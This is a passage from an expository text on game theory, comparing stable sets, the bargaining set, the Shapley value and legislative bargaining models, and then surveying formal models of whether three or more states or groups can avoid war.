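An empty core does not predict how the actors will divide the prize. They will still end up with some division, by agreement or by force, and game theorists have other ways to work out which divisions are likely. Some theories still consider only what each coalition is worth, but use a less demanding test of stability than the core. Others specify who may make an offer, who has to accept it and what follows a refusal. *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2016) calls these the blocking approach and the bargaining approach. They lead to very different divisions in the three-player majority game.

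### Stable sets

A division fails the core's test if any coalition can improve on it, even if the replacement would collapse at once. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution, which is older than the core, takes account of whether the replacement would last. A *stable set* is a set of allocations that meets two conditions:

- *Internal stability*: no allocation in the set dominates another allocation in the set.
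- *External stability*: for every allocation outside the set, some allocation in the set dominates it.

In the majority game, the three allocations (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½) form a stable set. The set is internally stable because moving from one of these allocations to another benefits only one actor, and no actor can seize anything alone. Going from (½, ½, 0) to (½, 0, ½), for instance, helps actor 3, hurts actor 2 and leaves actor 1 with the same share.

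External stability holds because in every division outside the set, at least two actors have less than half, and both gain if they take the prize and split it equally. From equal thirds any pair can do this, and from (0, 0.6, 0.4) actors 1 and 3 can. At least two actors must have less than half because if two had half or more each, they would hold the whole prize, and the division would be in the set.

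The division (½, ½, 0) belongs to the set even though actors 2 and 3 can block it. Actor 3 can offer actor 2 a share of 0.6, as in the cycle described earlier. But actors 1 and 3 would both gain by replacing the resulting division, (0, 0.6, 0.4), with (½, 0, ½). Actor 2 would then have given up half the prize and ended with nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a standard of behavior. If everyone expects two allies to share equally, an actor offered more than half would expect the deal not to last.

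The formal definition compares only one move at a time, so it leaves out this reasoning about what comes next. John Harsanyi criticized this omission in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* (1974), but the symmetric set also passes a test by Dutta and Vohra in which all the actors share the same expectations about later moves.

If war destroys part of the prize, the excluded actor may keep something. Suppose an attack destroys a tenth of it. The definition then gives a symmetric stable set made up of three line segments, one for each pair. The segment for actors 1 and 2 runs from (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The allies still have equal shares, and actor 3 keeps between 0 and 0.1, which is the bargaining range between the pair and actor 3.

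The majority game also has *discriminatory* stable sets, in which one actor always receives the same share. For example, actor 3 receives a fixed share c, which is at least zero but less than ½, and actors 1 and 2 divide the rest in any way. If c is 0.1, the set contains (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.9, 0, 0.1) and every other division in which actor 3 receives 0.1.

Internal stability holds because moving within the set leaves actor 3's share unchanged and helps only one of the others. External stability concerns divisions outside the set, which give actor 3 more or less than c. If actor 3 has more, actors 1 and 2 can split the excess. If it has less, actor 3 can join whichever of the other two has the smaller share and offer it everything except c. That actor had at most half, so it gains as long as 1 − c is more than half, which is why c has to be below ½.

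All three actors are equally strong, so strength doesn't explain actor 3's fixed share. That share need not be small. When c is 0.4, actor 3 does better than it would under an equal three-way split.

Every possible division of the prize is in some stable set, because at least one actor always has less than half, and the division belongs to the discriminatory set that fixes that actor's share at its current level. The theory therefore rules out nothing until one knows which standard of behavior the actors follow, and it does not explain how they come to follow one. William Lucas found a larger game with no stable set, and Nisan (2021), in the forum post *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, concludes from this that stable sets are inadequate as a general account of what happens in games.

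### Objections and counter-objections

A division belongs to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's *bargaining set*, from the 1960s, if every objection to it has an answer. To object, an actor has to name a rival it would exclude and a partner who would gain by joining it. The rival may answer by bidding for the same partner.

Under the division (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), actor 3 can object to actor 1's share by proposing to seize the prize with actor 2, giving 0.7 to actor 2 and keeping 0.3. Actor 1 cannot match that offer and keep its own 0.5, because the prize is too small for both. The objection stands, so the division is not in the bargaining set. An actor with a smaller share can always outbid one with a larger share, because it can give more away and still gain.

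An equal three-way split is the only division under which an actor threatened with exclusion can always match the rival offer and still keep at least its original share. If actor 1 proposes to exclude actor 2 and split the prize equally with actor 3, actor 2 can offer actor 3 the same half and keep the other half, which is more than its original third. The same response works against any other offer. Actor 1 must keep more than a third to gain, which leaves less than two-thirds for actor 3, so actor 2 can match the offer and also keep more than a third.

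This calculation assumes that all three actors stay together. Aumann's *Bargaining Sets* explains that the bargaining set addresses how the members of a coalition divide what they have, taking the coalition as given. If actors 1 and 2 have already formed a pair, the same test gives them half each, because a partner with less than half could outbid the other for actor 3's help. The bargaining set is therefore compatible with both a three-way peace and a successful attack by two on one.

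Equal thirds are still open to attack, since any two actors would gain by splitting the prize between themselves. The theory treats such a plan as harmless because the intended victim could make one of the other two a rival offer. Among armed actors, that offer has to arrive in time. Actor 2 may be able to win actor 3 back if alliances form slowly and in public, but if actors 1 and 3 agree in secret and attack without warning, they may defeat actor 2 before it can make its offer.

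### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also gives each of the three actors a third. It measures how much each actor contributes to the coalitions it could join, not whether the division would hold. If the actors join a coalition one at a time, with every order equally likely, an actor's value is the average amount by which its arrival raises the coalition's worth.

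In the majority game, the first actor to arrive adds nothing, the second turns a losing coalition into a winning one and adds 1, and the third adds nothing. Each actor comes second in two of the six possible orders, so its value is one third.

Shapley showed that this is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies three conditions. Actors in identical positions receive equal amounts. An actor that adds to any coalition only what it could get alone receives only that amount. If two games are combined by adding together what each coalition is worth in them, each actor receives the sum of its values in the two games. None of these conditions concerns whether a coalition would rebel. People who use the value as a standard of fairness usually appeal to these conditions, and political scientists also use it to measure power in voting bodies.

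The Shapley value can differ from the stable division even when the core is not empty. In the earlier example with strengths of 5, 3 and 2, where actor 1 needs one ally and can choose either, the core contains only (1, 0, 0). The Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), because each weaker actor is decisive in one of the six orders.

When actors are unequal and none has a veto, the theories differ on how much of the prize a stronger actor gets. In the earlier example with strengths of 3, 2, 2 and 2, where the strong actor needs one ally, its Shapley value is 1/2. Under the bargaining set, it gets anything from 2/5 to 4/7 if all four stay together. In one stable set, it gets 2/3 and its ally 1/3 when it wins, but it gets nothing when the three weaker actors combine and take 1/3 each.

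### When one actor makes an offer and the others vote

David Baron and John Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) is the best-known model of majority bargaining with a stated order of moves. In its simplest form, three legislators divide a dollar. One of them, chosen at random with equal probability, proposes a division, and the other two vote on it but cannot amend it. The proposal passes if one of them supports it. If it fails, nobody receives anything in that round, and a proposer is again chosen at random. A dollar received one round later is worth δ dollars today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Among armed actors, a proposal would be a plan to take the prize, and it would go ahead as soon as one other actor backed it.

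The usual solution assumes that the actors behave the same way in every round, whatever has happened before. Before chance picks a proposer, each expects one third of the dollar. An actor who rejects an offer therefore expects δ/3 from waiting and will accept anything at least that large. The proposer needs only one supporter, so it offers δ/3 to one actor, nothing to the other, and keeps 1 − δ/3. If δ is 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.7 and its partner receives 0.3.

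These figures fit the initial expectation. An actor has a one-third chance of proposing and receiving 1 − δ/3, and a one-third chance of being the partner and receiving δ/3, so its average share is one third.

The first proposal passes, although the core is empty. Under (0.7, 0.3, 0), the second and third actors get only 0.3 between them, and both could gain by splitting the whole dollar. The third actor would offer the second half, but the rules don't allow it to make an offer before the vote. If the second actor votes no, the third has only a one-third chance of proposing next. Even then, it would do better to offer 0.3 than to honor a promise of 0.5.

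The partner also does worse in Baron and Ferejohn's model than in the symmetric stable set, where allies share equally and each can threaten to leave for the third actor. The partner in the model can only refuse and wait. Laboratory experiments can test this difference in shares.

A small change in the rules can produce a much more unequal division. Suppose the actors know that actor 1 will propose first, then actor 2, then actor 3, and that nobody gets anything if all three proposals fail. Assume also that an actor votes yes when refusing would gain it nothing. In the third round, actor 3 would take everything, because the others would gain nothing by refusing. Actor 1 would therefore gain nothing by refusing in the second round, so actor 2 could take everything with actor 1's vote. Since actor 3 would get nothing in the second round, actor 1 can take the whole prize in the first with actor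 3's vote.

### When each agreement becomes the next default

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, bargaining ends with the first agreement. *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (Kalandrakis 2004) studies actors who divide a new dollar in every period, as three factions might divide a country's oil revenue each year. If a proposal fails, they divide the dollar as they did in the previous period. In one equilibrium, the proposer eventually takes the whole dollar in every period, whatever the first division and however patient the actors are.

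*On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis, 2001), the working-paper version, sets out the steps. Suppose last period's division was (0.7, 0.3, 0).

- If actor 1 or actor 2 proposes, it can take everything with actor 3's vote. Actor 3 receives nothing under the default anyway.
- If actor 3 proposes, it needs the support of an actor who has something to lose. It chooses the cheaper one, actor 2, and proposes (0, 0.3, 0.7).

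Actor 3 has a positive reason to vote for a proposal that gives it nothing. Once one actor has the whole dollar, the default leaves the other two with nothing. If actor 3 proposes next, it can take everything with the support of the other actor that has nothing, instead of having to give actor 2 its 0.3. For the same reason, an actor with a small share may vote to give it up.

If a division leaves exactly one actor with nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that the next proposer takes everything. Every later proposer does the same, because at least one of the other actors always has nothing to lose. Kalandrakis calculates that the expected time to reach this pattern is at most 2.5 periods. Each actor then receives the entire dollar in about a third of periods and nothing in the rest. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* extends the result to committees in which some members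 are more likely to propose than others.

Earlier work on majority voting had suggested that outcomes might move endlessly among all the alternatives. In this equilibrium, only three divisions eventually occur, and the same one can occur twice in a row, but they are as unequal as possible. Kalandrakis connects this result to legislative budget negotiations, which commonly have a fixed default, often zero spending.

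The table compares the predictions for three equal actors when fighting destroys nothing.

| Theory | Predicted division | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Core | None | Everything |
| Symmetric stable set | Half each for two actors, nothing for the third | Which two |
| Discriminatory stable sets | A fixed share below half for one actor, any split of the rest | Who receives the fixed share, its size, and the split |
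| Bargaining set | A third each if all stay together, half each for a pair that has formed | Which coalition forms |
| Shapley value | A third each, as a measure of power or fairness | Whether any division would hold |
| Baron and Ferejohn | 1 − δ/3 for the proposer, δ/3 for one partner | Who proposes and who the partner is |
| Kalandrakis | Eventually, everything for each period's proposer | Who proposes in each period |

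Most of these predictions are compatible with an average share of one third, but the divisions themselves range from equal shares to one actor taking everything, even though the worth of each coalition is the same throughout. In the bargaining models, the results depend on who may propose, in what order, and what happens if a proposal fails. These rules can therefore produce prompt agreement even where no division is stable, and different rules favor different actors.

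### Who enforces the rules?

Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, defend the use of cooperative models, which need no order of moves. A legislature can stop a member from making an offer out of turn, but three armies have no such authority above them. Without strong institutions, they argue, the actors would contest any proposed rules as well. They cite Aumann's view that "procedures are not really all that relevant" and that the possibilities for forming coalitions, promising and threatening decide the outcome. Cooperative models can still give definite predictions. For example, Rowat and Kerber find that when holding wealth adds to strength, three otherwise identical actors with an empty core have a single stable set, which contains three divisions.

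The objection is serious because Baron and Ferejohn's procedure gives each actor an expected third of the prize before chance selects a proposer. Two of them can therefore gain by refusing to take part, just as they can with an equal lottery. Any two actors who can overturn every division can also overturn every procedure, if they care only about their expected shares and breaking the rules is no more destructive than seizing the prize. The procedure adds stability only if breaking its rules would be more destructive than attacking an agreed division.

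However, the order in which actors move does not always depend on their consent. A state that can mobilize in days may be able to attack with an ally before a slower rival can make a counter-offer. Geography or secrecy may also prevent two actors from negotiating. The proposer's advantage in Baron and Ferejohn's model could then arise without any agreed rules. To apply the model to armed actors, one has to identify what keeps the excluded actor from bidding for the partner before the attack begins.

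## Can the threat of coalitions alone make war unavoidable?

When only two states bargain, war requires something that prevents a deal, such as hidden information or a promise that nobody can enforce. Theorists disagree about whether adding more actors can cause a war without such obstacles. Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, finds that no division of money can satisfy a society with enough rival groups. Krainin finds that three states always avoid war. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, finds that three states may be unable to avoid fighting over a policy, but can always settle a dispute over a divisible good. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about who can fight together, how allies share what they win, and whether the actors can pay each other.

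### A society that can split in many ways

Ray studies conflict within one society. Its members differ in class, religion, region and ethnicity, and any of these characteristics, which he calls *markers*, can define a group that fights the rest. His examples from India include the Naxalites (revolutionaries who organize by class), religious fundamentalists, caste groups, farmers and the people of Punjab. Ray assumes that everyone has full information and that society can commit to any transfer of money. Even so, transfers designed to satisfy the poor may leave a region or a religious minority with a reason to fight. The argument is strongest when the markers cut across each other. The problem would not arise if every marker picked out the same people, for instance if the poor all lived in the north.

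When a group starts a conflict, the rest of society unites against it, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Exerting effort r reduces a person's payoff by r^α/α, where α is greater than 1, so each extra unit of effort reduces it by more than the last. Ray assumes that each side's leader can get every member to contribute whatever is best for the side as a whole.

Suppose the prize is money, such as oil revenue, and the winners divide it equally among themselves. Let m be the group's share of the population and β the fraction of the prize that survives the fighting. Winning is worth β/m to each member of the group and β/(1 − m) to everyone else. Members of a small group therefore have more to gain and make more effort per person. The group's probability of winning is

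p = m^k / (m^k + (1 − m)^k), where k = (α − 1)/α,

and after subtracting the cost of its effort, the group as a whole expects

β[kp + (1 − k)p²].

In the quadratic case, α is 2 and k is ½. Suppose a group has a tenth of the population and fighting destroys nothing apart from the effort. Each member makes three times as much effort as each opponent. Since the opponents are nine times as numerous, the group supplies a quarter of all the effort and wins with probability 1/4. Its expected payoff is half of (0.25 + 0.0625), or about 15.6% of the prize. Equal sharing would give it 10%, so it prefers to fight.

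Society can easily buy off one such group. In a conflict, the group expects 15.6% of the prize and the other nine-tenths of the population expect 65.6%, while the effort on both sides uses up the remaining 18.75%. Any settlement that gives the group between 15.6% and 34.4% leaves both sides better off. But if society consists of ten groups of this size, and any of them can fight the rest, their demands add up to 156% of the prize.

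The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

| Each group's share of the population | Chance of winning | Expected share of the prize, after effort | Total demand if such groups make up all of society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12.5% | 7.0% | 352% |
| 1/10 | 25% | 15.6% | 156% |
| 1/5 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 111% |
| 1/4 | 36.6% | 25% | 100% |
| 1/3 | 41.4% | 29.3% | 88% |

Groups with less than a quarter of the population would reject an equal division, while larger ones would accept it. Destruction from fighting lowers this threshold and reduces what every group demands. But if ten groups each make up a tenth of the population, no stable division exists unless fighting destroys at least 36% of the prize.

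In the last row, three equal groups can share the prize equally in peace. If two of them fought the third together, they could expect only 46% of the prize, much less than the two-thirds they already hold. The danger in this private-prize case comes from small groups that will probably lose but fight hard because so few people would share the winnings, whereas in the three-player majority game it comes from a large coalition that is sure to win. Ray links this to the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups are highly motivated in a conflict and so more effective than expected for their size.

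### Why the demands cannot all fit

Ray's proof for any number of groups uses balancing weights, as the Bondareva–Shapley theorem does. Suppose all the groups are below the threshold size and have weights that add up to 1 across the groups each person belongs to. In a peaceful allocation, each group would have to hold at least what it expects from fighting, which is a larger fraction of the prize than its share of the population. When multiplied by the weights, the groups' holdings add up to the whole prize, as in the earlier proof, and their population shares add up to 1. The whole prize would therefore have to be larger than itself, so no peaceful allocation exists.

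The simplest case is a society made up of separate small groups, where every weight is 1. The groups can also overlap. For example, nine equal districts might surround a lake, where two neighboring districts can fight together but no district can fight alone. Every district belongs to two of the nine pairs, so each pair has a weight of one half. A pair has 22.2% of the population and, in the quadratic case, expects 23.5% of the prize. With these weights, the nine pairs' demands add up to about 106% of the prize, so no division can satisfy them all.

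Ray remarks that six separate groups of a tenth each are enough to make conflict inevitable. By his formula, though, those six demand only 93.75% of the prize, so society could meet all their demands and leave 6.25% for the other 40% of the population. Six groups are enough only if some of the remaining people can fight too. A seventh group with just 2% of the population would expect about 7%, more than the 6.25% left. If the remaining 40% could fight as a single group, they would expect 32.6%, and the total demand would be 126% of the prize.

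Ray also notes that his model has no *characteristic function*, a list of what each coalition is worth regardless of what the others do. A group's payoff depends on how hard the rest of society fights. Ray can calculate a definite payoff for each group because he assumes that everyone else stays united. If the others split up once the fighting began, several sides might fight at once. He conjectures that his results would hold even if groups foresaw this, but does not prove it.

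"Inevitable" is also too strong if society can revise its transfers. Under any allocation, some group would rather fight than keep what it has, but a new transfer would leave both that group and everyone else better off than a war would. If society could change the transfers whenever a group prepared to fight, it could buy off each group in turn. Conflict follows if the transfers must be fixed in advance or change too slowly. Ray has slow change in mind when he describes how the model might extend over time. A government might use progressive taxes and land reform to prevent class conflict, and then face a religious group that these measures do not satisfy.

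### When the winners do not have to share

The result reverses when the prize is a public good for the group that wins it, such as state support for its religion. Each member's benefit then doesn't depend on the group's size, so members of a small group no longer have more to gain. If the other side also has a public good that all its members value, everyone makes the same effort, and a group with a tenth of the population wins with probability one tenth.

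Let the benefit to each member be 1, and suppose the largest group has 60% of the population. In peace, society provides that group's preferred good and compensates everyone else. If each member of the majority pays 0.4 and each person in the minority receives 0.6, everyone gets a net benefit of 0.6. With quadratic costs, a member of the majority would expect 0.48 from fighting and a member of a group with a tenth of the population would expect 0.055, so nobody gains by starting a conflict.

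Ray proves that equal sharing is always safe when the opponents of every group form a single group with a common public good. If the opponents are divided, they have less to gain from winning, and equal sharing can fail. Suppose a group containing half the population faces five separate groups of a tenth each. With quadratic costs, members of the large group would expect 0.58 each from fighting but only 0.5 from equal sharing. A transfer from the smaller groups could still satisfy them.

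Money is the easiest prize to divide, but in Ray's model transfers of money fail to keep the peace when enough groups can fight over the money. Transfers would settle conflicts over religious supremacy if people would accept money for it, but often they won't. Ray therefore expects persistent conflict over oil and jobs, and over religion or political power where no payment is acceptable. He expects peaceful bargains over public goods that people will trade for money, such as schools or clinics for particular groups. He had no data that sorted conflicts this way, so the prediction remained untested.

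### Three states and one policy

Gallop finds a danger in a different kind of dispute, in which three states must settle on a policy, represented as a point on a line. Each state loses an amount equal to the distance between its preferred policy and the actual one. If two states fight, each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. The winner imposes its preferred policy, and the fighting itself harms both. All the states have full information, and any agreement they reach is binding.

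Suppose state 1 wants a policy of 0, state 2 wants 0.2 and state 3 wants 1. Their strengths are 1, 1 and 3. If states 1 and 2 were alone, a war between them would be an even gamble between 0 and 0.2. Both would accept a policy of 0.1, because it is as good for each of them as the gamble is on average, and it avoids the cost of war.

With state 3 present, each state can choose whom to attack. State 1 can still attack state 2 and expect an average policy of 0.1, so it rejects anything above 0.1 + c₁, where c₁ is its cost of war. State 3 would beat state 1 with probability 3/4. The average policy after that war is 0.75, so state 3 rejects anything below 0.75 − c₃. No policy is acceptable to both if

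c₁ + c₃ < 0.65.

The two states are comparing the offer with different wars. Each war has its own bargaining range, and the ranges need not overlap. State 3 can do slightly better by attacking state 2, because the policy would be 0.2 rather than 0 if state 3 lost. This raises the average policy to 0.8 and the limit on the combined costs to 0.7.

These limits assume that the state left out of a war stays out. In Gallop's model it may join, and each state then wins the three-way war in proportion to its strength. If state 1 attacks state 2, state 3 will join whenever its cost of fighting is below 0.54. A three-way war would lead to an average policy of 0.64, which is much worse for state 1 than 0.1, so state 1 will accept a wider range of policies when state 3 might join.

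The same three states can end up in any of Gallop's four outcomes, depending on the costs of war. State 2 accepts the policies at issue, and its cost is 0.5 throughout the table.

| Costs of states 1 and 3 | Highest policy state 1 accepts | Lowest policy state 3 accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Peace, with no need for a threat to join |
| 0.05 and 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.19 | State 1 attacks state 2, and state 3 stays out |
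| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | Peace, because state 3 would join a war between the other two |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.70 | War, with two or three states depending on the offer |

In the last row, an offer above 0.70 leads state 1 to attack state 2, and state 3 joins. A lower offer leads state 3 to attack state 1 while state 2 stays out. Gallop assumes the offer comes from something like an unbiased mediator, who proposes a peaceful settlement if one exists and state 2's preferred policy otherwise. Under that rule, the offer is 0.2, so the war has two participants.

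Gallop illustrates the four outcomes with real cases. He thinks China would rather attack Taiwan than accept any policy acceptable to both Taiwan and the United States, but the prospect of American intervention deters it. He cites Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon as a failure of deterrence, where no compromise could satisfy both Israel and Syria, and Syria could neither prevent the invasion nor ignore it.

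If every war would draw in all three states, an acceptable policy would always exist. Each state would compare the offer with the same gamble, and none would prefer the gamble to the gamble's average result, because each state's losses rise in proportion to the policy's distance from what it wants. War in this model therefore depends on the possibility that some state stays out.

To see how often this happens, Gallop simulated 6,888,000 combinations of costs, strengths and preferences. War occurred in 75,051 of them, or about 1.1%. It became more common as preferences grew further apart, and less common as strengths became more unequal. The overall rate depends on the values he chose to include, so it is not an estimate of how often real disputes lead to war.

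### Why three states can divide a good but not agree on a policy

None of these wars requires a coalition. Each state fights for its own preferred policy, even when two share an enemy. Gallop's result therefore shows that a choice of targets can make war unavoidable, but it does not test whether the threat of two actors combining to take what belongs to a third can do the same.

He reports that the result no longer holds when the three states bargain over a divisible good, because some division is then always preferred to war by all three. One such division gives each state a share proportional to its strength. With strengths of 1, 1 and 3, the shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose state 3 attacks state 1, and the winner takes both of their shares. State 3 wins 0.8 with probability 3/4, for an expected 0.6. This equals its current share, so the cost of war leaves it worse off. The same is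 true of every other two-state war and of a war among all three.

For two states to profit, they would have to fight as one side, share what they took and be stronger together than their separate strengths suggest. The majority game gives any pair this advantage by making it certain to win, which is why the game has an empty core even though the states in Gallop's model can settle. Gallop recognizes that his policy model can't represent cases like the division of Poland, where Prussia, Austria and Russia each wanted as large a share as possible.

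Gallop also examines what happens when allies have a bonus in battle. A small bonus changes little. A larger one makes war less likely, though the wars that do occur have more participants. With a very large bonus, the game becomes equivalent to bargaining between two sides. In the earlier calculations for a divisible prize, extra strength for allies had the opposite effect, because two actors could use it to rob the third. When the dispute is over a policy, a state that joins a war takes the side whose preference is closer to its own, and the prospect of facing two allies can deter an attacker.

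Gallop (2015), in *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory*, extends the analysis to any number of states. He finds that when more than two states are involved, disputes over territory are significantly more peaceful than disputes over policy. This seems to contradict Ray, who finds private prizes more dangerous than public ones, and Gallop notes the contrast.

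Two assumptions account for much of the difference between Ray's model and Gallop's. First, Ray's groups can compensate each other for a public good, while Gallop's states can only choose a policy. If Gallop's states could also pay each other, they could avoid both of the wars in the table. In the second row, for example, an offer of 0.2 would leave state 1 slightly worse off than fighting would. State 2 could prevent the attack with a payment worth a little over 0.05, and it would lose 0.6 on average in the war. Second, Ray's small groups fight harder when they can keep the winnings to themselves, while Gallop's states have the same strength whatever is at stake.

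### Alliances with fixed terms

Krainin's assumptions guarantee a stable outcome when three states bargain only once. The majority game has an empty core, so either his assumptions must exclude that game or his test of stability must be weaker than the core.

A stronger ally makes a threat against the third state more effective, but also demands a larger share of what the alliance gains. Krainin finds that states form *balancing* alliances, joining the weaker side, when each state's payoff inside an alliance always falls as its partner's resources rise. They form *bandwagoning* alliances, joining the stronger side, when that payoff always rises. His results suggest that the assumption that matters is one both conditions share, that the partners' resources determine the payoff from an alliance and a state cannot change it by outbidding a rival.

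Fixed terms like these are enough to end the cycle of offers and counter-offers. Suppose three actors have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, any two can take the prize together, and allies always divide it in proportion to strength.

- Actor 1 would get 5/9 with actor 2 and 5/8 with actor 3, so it prefers actor 3.
- Actor 2 would get 4/9 with actor 1 and 4/7 with actor 3, so it also prefers actor 3.
- Actor 3 would get 3/8 with actor 1 and 3/7 with actor 2, so it prefers actor 2.

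Actors 2 and 3 are each other's first choice, so neither will leave. In general, the two weakest actors choose each other if everyone prefers the weakest available partner, and the two strongest do if everyone prefers the strongest. A cycle would need actor 1 to prefer actor 2, actor 2 to prefer actor 3, and actor 3 to prefer actor 1, which cannot happen when all three rank partners by strength in the same direction.

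The alliance breaks if actor 1 can offer actor 3 half the prize. Actor 3 would gain by accepting, but actor 2 could then make a better offer to one of them, so the core would again be empty. The claim that three states always avoid war therefore depends heavily on whether a state can attract an ally by accepting a smaller share than its strength would normally bring. States do bargain over spoils in advance, so it is hard to assume that strength alone determines each ally's share. That assumption is more plausible if a strong ally could take back whatever it had promised a weak one.

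Even with open bidding, war does not have to follow, because the third actor can concede or try to win over one of its opponents. If the actors have full information and enough time to reply, they may keep breaking alliances and offering new concessions without fighting. The threat of coalitions makes war unavoidable only if something also prevents these replies, such as a surprise attack or a division that the actors cannot revise.

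### Changes in strength

In a later model with any number of countries, full information no longer prevents war. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) lets each country's military strength change over time, partly by chance and partly according to how much the country consumes. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads to all of them.

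Patience can lead to war, as a simplified case with two states shows. The prize produces an income of 1 each year. State A would win a war today with probability 0.8, but from next year on its chance will be only 0.5. A war permanently destroys a tenth of the income. By fighting now, A can expect 0.72 a year. If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive this year is the whole income of 1. After that, B will accept no less than the 0.45 a year it could expect from a war, so A can get at most 0.55 a year. If income a year from now is worth δ times as much as income today, A fights when δ is above about 0.62, because one good year then cannot make up for the worse years that follow.

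This is the familiar commitment problem, since B cannot credibly promise to leave A a large share once A is weaker. The problem can arise between just two countries, without any coalitions.

Krainin and Wiseman find that for countries with limited patience, peace is easier to sustain when the countries are equally strong or when something preserves the existing inequalities. The number of countries has no consistent effect in their model, so adding a third does not in itself make peace harder to sustain. In Gallop's model of a policy dispute, however, adding a third state is enough to cause wars that two states would avoid.

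A third party can also matter by affecting where armies are. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (Nakao 2020) places one state between two rivals that cannot reach each other. The central state disputes one prize with its western rival and another with its eastern rival. If the disputes are independent and all three states have full information, each dispute has a bargaining range and ends peacefully.

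Nakao then lets the result in the west change the balance in the east. If the central state wins in the west, it can move its whole army east, but if it loses, it has fewer troops left. In one version of the model, only the western state knows its own cost of fighting, so the central state may offer too little and provoke a war. The eastern state must then decide whether to attack at once or wait.

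Suppose the eastern state has a 0.5 probability of winning if it attacks while the central state is also fighting in the west. If it waits, its chance falls to 0.3 if the central state wins in the west and rises to 0.6 if the central state loses there. When those two results are equally likely, waiting gives an average chance of 0.45, so the eastern state attacks now. Nakao compares this with Russia's challenge to Napoleon while France was fighting in Spain and Portugal.

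In the other version, the central state starts the western war, hoping to defeat one enemy before the other is ready. Nakao's example is Germany's attack on France in 1914. Suppose the central state's chance of winning in the east is 0.5 now, but would be 0.8 after a victory in the west and 0.4 after a defeat. If its chance of winning in the west is 0.6, fighting there raises its average chance in the east to 0.64. It attacks when this gain of 0.14, multiplied by the value of the eastern prize and by the chance that the western war ends quickly, exceeds the combined costs of the western war to the central state and its western enemy.

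Nakao uses private information about the eastern state's costs to explain why war breaks out in the east as well. But the condition for attacking in the west is the same if those costs are known. A central state with full information could still start a western war to gain better terms in the east, where the eastern state would then concede without a fight. In the model, the western state can offer territory but has no way to promise that it will stay out of the way while the central army moves east. A third state can therefore create a commitment problem between the other two without joining a coalition with either.

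### Does a third actor make war more or less likely?

Gallop concludes that bargaining among three players is more likely to end in war than bargaining between two. McDonald and Galambos (2024), in *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation*, find that leaving out the third actor makes war look more likely than it is. Both results can be correct because they are comparisons with different two-actor models.

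In the simulations by McDonald and Galambos, a state may first offer to absorb a weaker neighbor, which would gain protection but lose control of its policy and taxes. A third state then decides whether to attack. In the three-actor version, the first two states consider this possible attack when deciding whether to unite. In the two-actor version, the neighbor ignores it. They created 70,875 artificial international systems with different costs of war, tax rates, populations and political preferences, and ran each version 100 times in every system.

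| Outcome | Two-actor version | Three-actor version |
|---|---|---|
| No union and no war | 59.1% | 61.2% |
| Peaceful union | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Union followed by war | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| War without a union | 33.2% | 28.1% |

War occurs in 38.8% of cases in the two-actor version and 32.7% in the three-actor version. Part of the difference comes from weak states that deter an attack by uniting with a protector, which happens in 4.3% of the three-actor cases. In another 7.8%, a weak state preserves peace by staying independent as a buffer, because the third state would attack a union but not the weak state alone. A union can also cause a war, but this happens in only 1.6% of cases.

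McDonald and Galambos warn against relying too much on the overall rates, which depend on how they generated the actors. The share of three-actor cases that ended in war fell from 44.7% when the average war destroyed 1% of a state's resources to 21.2% when it destroyed 9%.

The simulation results differ from Gallop's mainly because the simulated states cannot bargain over shares. A state attacks if it prefers conquest to the existing situation, and its victim cannot offer it a concession. Wars are therefore common even without a third actor, and a protector can prevent some of them. In Gallop's model, two states with full information always reach a settlement, so a third can only add wars. Neither comparison includes two actors who agree to attack a third and divide what it owns, which is the threat that leaves the majority game without a stable division.

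## Does fear of being attacked next restrain a winning coalition?

In Jackson and Morelli's example, the two victors can safely settle with each other once they have defeated the third country. Suppose instead that one victor could then defeat the other. The weaker victor would have helped remove the only country that might have protected it. If it foresees this, it may refuse to join the first attack, and all three countries may survive even though the core is empty.

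### Giving up resources to survive

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, models states that fight with the resources they hold and have no court to enforce their agreements. He calls a system stable when every state can guarantee its own survival, as *Balance of Power and System Stability* explains. He finds that systems of two to five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number.

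Conflict of interest between allies helps restrain them because it gives each a reason to stop the other from gaining too much. Suppose two states attack a third, which can resist only one of them. The unopposed attacker absorbs the victim's resources. If it gained more than half of the total, it could defeat the other two together, so its partner has to change sides before it reaches that point. How much the victim keeps depends on how fast the unopposed attacker absorbs resources and how long the other states take to redirect their forces.

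Wagner calls these details somewhat artificial. He argues more generally that victims survive partly because states can't stop their allies from exploiting the division of the spoils. He suggests the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example.

A threatened state may also be able to survive by giving up some of its resources. Niou and Ordeshook's *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986) distinguishes *system stability*, in which no state's existence is threatened, from *resource stability*, in which no state's resources are threatened. They developed the theory further in a 1989 book with Gregory Rose.

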